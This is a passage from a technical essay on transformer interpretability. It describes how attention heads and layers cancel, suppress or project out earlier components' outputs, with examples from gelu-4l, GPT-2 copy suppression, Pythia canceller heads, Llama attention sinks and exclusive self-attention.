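measures how much of b the later head adds or takes away. At r = −1 it cancels b exactly, and at r = −0.5 it removes half. Cosine similarity can hide this. If b = (2, 0) and h = (−2, 6), the later head cancels b completely, but the cosine is only −0.32 because h also contains something else. The ratios of several heads add up, so they can also reveal a removal that no single head completes.

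A negative ratio doesn't prove that the later head responds to b. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model that must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. One head adds both names, and the other adds the correct name minus the wrong one. The wrong name roughly cancels, even though the heads work in parallel and neither receives the other's output. Showing that a later head subtracts b requires removing b from its input and checking that the negative output disappears.

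### Clean-up in a four-layer model

In 2023, researchers found attention heads that remove another head's output in gelu-4l, a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream throughout the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then subtract from it. Across 300 texts, the median of their summed projection ratios was −0.90, so together they typically cancel about nine tenths of the vector.

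The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that the third layer's heads use to compute their values. They left the attention weights and all other inputs to that layer unchanged. Most of the negative output disappeared, and much of the first head's vector remained after the layer. The later heads therefore respond to the first head's output.

The erased vector doesn't look like noise. The first head seems to encode position, and feeding it unrelated text hardly changed its apparent effect on the output, so tokens at the same position in different texts probably receive similar vectors. The vector stays available for a full layer before the six heads erase it, which would make sense if the second layer uses it and later layers need the space. But the experiments didn't show what uses the vector or whether the model predicts worse when the vector isn't erased.

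Clean-up can mislead researchers who study heads one at a time. The common method of direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the model's output matrix to estimate which next words the head makes more likely. By this measure, the first head helped to predict "bottom" after "either on the top or on the", although its output hardly depends on the input words. The part of the later heads' output that came from the first head's output had a correlation of −0.72 with the first head's apparent contribution, so most of that contribution does not reach the prediction.

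### Copy suppression in GPT-2

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, whose twelve layers are numbered from zero. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's output score, which makes "war" more likely.

In an idealized form, this is associative retrieval in reverse. Let eₜ be the direction that marks an earlier token as the word t, and uₜ the direction that raises the output score of t. The head looks for a token with eₜ when the current vector contains uₜ, so its score matrix is roughly

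M ≈ Σₜ uₜeₜᵀ

When the head attends to that token, it writes a negative multiple of uₜ, so its value-output matrix is OV ≈ −cM for some positive c. The head therefore increases the memory energy, moving the vector away from the pattern it matches best.

The weights largely fit this description. For 95.7% of the words in the vocabulary, a vector that predicts the word gives its highest attention score to that word. For 84.7%, attending to the word makes its output score one of the ten that fall the most.

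McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by restricting the head in two ways. It could read only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the output score of the token it read. The restricted head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. This figure covers one head in a small, old model. The researchers also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models.

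Copy suppression lowers the score of a guess, whether the guess is right or wrong. Suppose a text says that John and Mary went shopping, then stops just before naming the person Mary hands a bottle of milk. Several heads copy the correct next word, "John", and the suppressing heads lower its score. On average, the head reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name, the suppressing heads had less to suppress. The drop in suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads, which confirms that suppression depends on the earlier copying.

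One of their theories is that such heads form to correct an early tendency toward naive copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on the same kind of sentence at different points in training. Early on, the models preferred the wrong name. The 160M model chose correctly only 32% of the time at step 2,000, even though its overall loss kept falling. The head that would later do most to lower the wrong name gave that name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at that step, but 85% a thousand steps later. Moving the head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap to the final model's preference, and the equivalent change closed 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Copying appeared before suppression, which fits the theory, but Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could also explain this order.

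### Opposition without erasure

Studies of newer models often report suppression by means other than subtraction. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters four labelled examples of a rule and a fifth case to label. Some heads, which Wang calls "writers", supported the correct label, while others, called "cancellers", opposed it. Accuracy started at 55% to 61%, and removing the cancellers raised it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

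The cancellers don't seem to erase what the writers wrote, because removing the cancellers has a similar effect even when the writers are already gone. In the 410M model on one family of rules, removing the cancellers raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.29 with the writers in place and by 0.25 with the writers removed. The other five combinations of model and rule family show a similar pattern.

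The cancellers subtract something that is harmful in some tasks but not in others. When the task was to produce antonyms, removing the same group of heads lowered the correct word's output score by 1.56, so the heads were helping. If they subtracted only noise, they should not help one task and hurt another so clearly.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) describes a different way to avoid an answer. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model should avoid "Madrid". In Gemma 3 12B, some heads that normally retrieve the answer pay less attention to "Spain", while MLP neurons promote alternatives such as "Paris". Most of this effect comes from changes in the attention weights, and the value vectors change little. The model thus keeps "Madrid" from building up rather than subtracting it. But across eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude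 Sonnet 5, negation left the answer unchanged in 37% to 71% of the cases that the model had originally answered correctly.

The strongest evidence for literal removal in larger models is that neighbouring layers tend to write opposing vectors. When Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of the contribution from the first layer of a pair, the second layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. By examining how small changes in the first layer's output affect the second, they also found a subspace in which the second layer removes about one unit for every unit the first adds, and a smaller subspace that it reinforces. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing unsuitable ones.

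In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections are most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. The first token has no corrections. The pattern involves MLPs as well as heads. It also differs from the clean-up in gelu-4l, where the vector remains for a full layer before it is removed.

### Weak directions that a model needs

A component can look like noise because it fits the dominant structure poorly. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) tested this in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The output matrix turns a token vector into a score for every possible next word. Its singular vectors are directions in the residual stream that can be ranked by how strongly they affect those scores. The weakest 5% have almost no direct effect, so discarding them by projection might seem harmless.

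In the 13B model, discarding the weakest 5% of directions after most of the early layers raised the loss sharply. These directions carry the signal that makes the first token an attention sink, and an MLP near the start of the network writes that token's enormous vector almost entirely along them. When Cancedda swapped the weak components between texts, which leaves the first token unchanged, including the weakest 5% in the swap did little extra damage. Removing the weakest 5% from the first token alone brought the damage back. Discarding a quarter of all directions after layer 12 while keeping the weakest 5% raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

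"Weak" here means having little influence on the output scores, which is different from having low variance. The first token's vector is so long that principal component analysis over all tokens could rank its direction near the top. A method that defines noise as whatever lies outside the main directions can therefore classify the same direction as noise or signal, depending on whether it ranks directions by influence or variance.

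The last few layers erase the first token's sink vector and replace it with a prediction of the next word, a clear case of a large model removing information it has already used. MLPs and attention heads both contribute. The heads can't do this by averaging over neighbouring tokens, because the first token can attend only to itself.

### Projecting out a token's own value

Exclusive self-attention builds a removal step into every head. If y is the average of the values and v is the updated token's own value, the head outputs

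z = y − (y·v / ‖v‖²) v

This is a projection that removes one direction, which differs from token to token. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out that it removes more than the token's own contribution to the average, because other tokens' values can also have a component along v.

When the values are all similar, the factor in front of v is close to 1, so z is close to y − v, the difference between the average and the token's own value that the A − I layers also compute. In the three-token example, the factor is 0.88. For the first token, the exclusive head outputs (0.12, −0.31) and A − I gives (0, −0.36), so both mainly subtract the token's deviation. But when the other tokens' values are at right angles to v, the exclusive head passes them on unchanged, while A − I still subtracts v.

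According to Zhai, a standard head's output overlaps with v because tokens give themselves a fairly large weight and the value vectors within a text tend to point in similar directions. The benefit of removing the overlap grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 16,384 tokens. But removal also lets a head output nothing by placing its weight on the token itself, since that weight no longer contributes to the output. This can't easily explain the whole benefit, which persisted when Zhai added learned sink tokens to both models.

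He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, applied the same removal to models trained without it. They also tried a milder version that keeps the token's own contribution and removes only what other tokens add along v. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Full removal | Own contribution kept |
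|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, seven short tasks | 61.6% | 53.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, seven short tasks | 73.4% | 63.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, texts of 12,000 tokens | 79.3% | 39.2% | 62.0% |

He and colleagues conclude that what other tokens add along v is largely redundant. This holds for the short tasks, but removing this component lowers scores by 17 points on long texts, so trained models evidently use it and it isn't simply noise. A network can still learn to do without it. In models trained with full removal from the start, average accuracy rose by 0.7 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 1.5 points at 2.7 billion, much as in Zhai's experiments.

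Other developers have adopted softer forms of the method. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a language model that removes a learned fraction of the component along v and then applies a gate to each head's output.

### A test for collective removal

Collective removal and head-specific subtraction make opposite predictions about an error that all tokens share. To test this, one could add a small vector to one token in a group of related tokens, then to every token in the group, and compare how much of the vector remains in each case relative to the group's shared part.

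Suppose the attention weights are fixed, and a token gives 0.39 to itself, as in the three-token example, and the rest to its neighbours. An averaging head with OV equal to the identity doubles the shared part and multiplies a vector added to that token alone by 1.39, so the added vector falls to 70% of its relative size. If every token carries the vector, it also doubles, and its relative size does not change. A head whose OV reverses only the added direction leaves 61% of the vector when that token alone carries it, and none when every token does.

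Evidence from a large model would favour collective removal if an error in one token shrank relative to the part the tokens share, shrank more when the context contained more related tokens, and survived when all of them carried it. The same pattern should appear in many directions, including ones that no particular earlier component writes. The patching test in gelu-4l can't distinguish the two explanations, because it removed the first head's vector from all tokens at once. Patrawala and colleagues found about one extra correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of context, which fits collective removal but could also mean that longer contexts produce more proposals to reject.

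The test should measure whole attention layers as well as single heads. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) found in *Beyond Components* that one head can perform several separate functions along different directions, so a head that subtracts one direction may copy another. A function can also be spread over several heads. In preliminary work on an 18-layer model, *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described attention layers with features that could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A common kind of feature gave positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one, so it computed a difference that cancels what the two tokens share.
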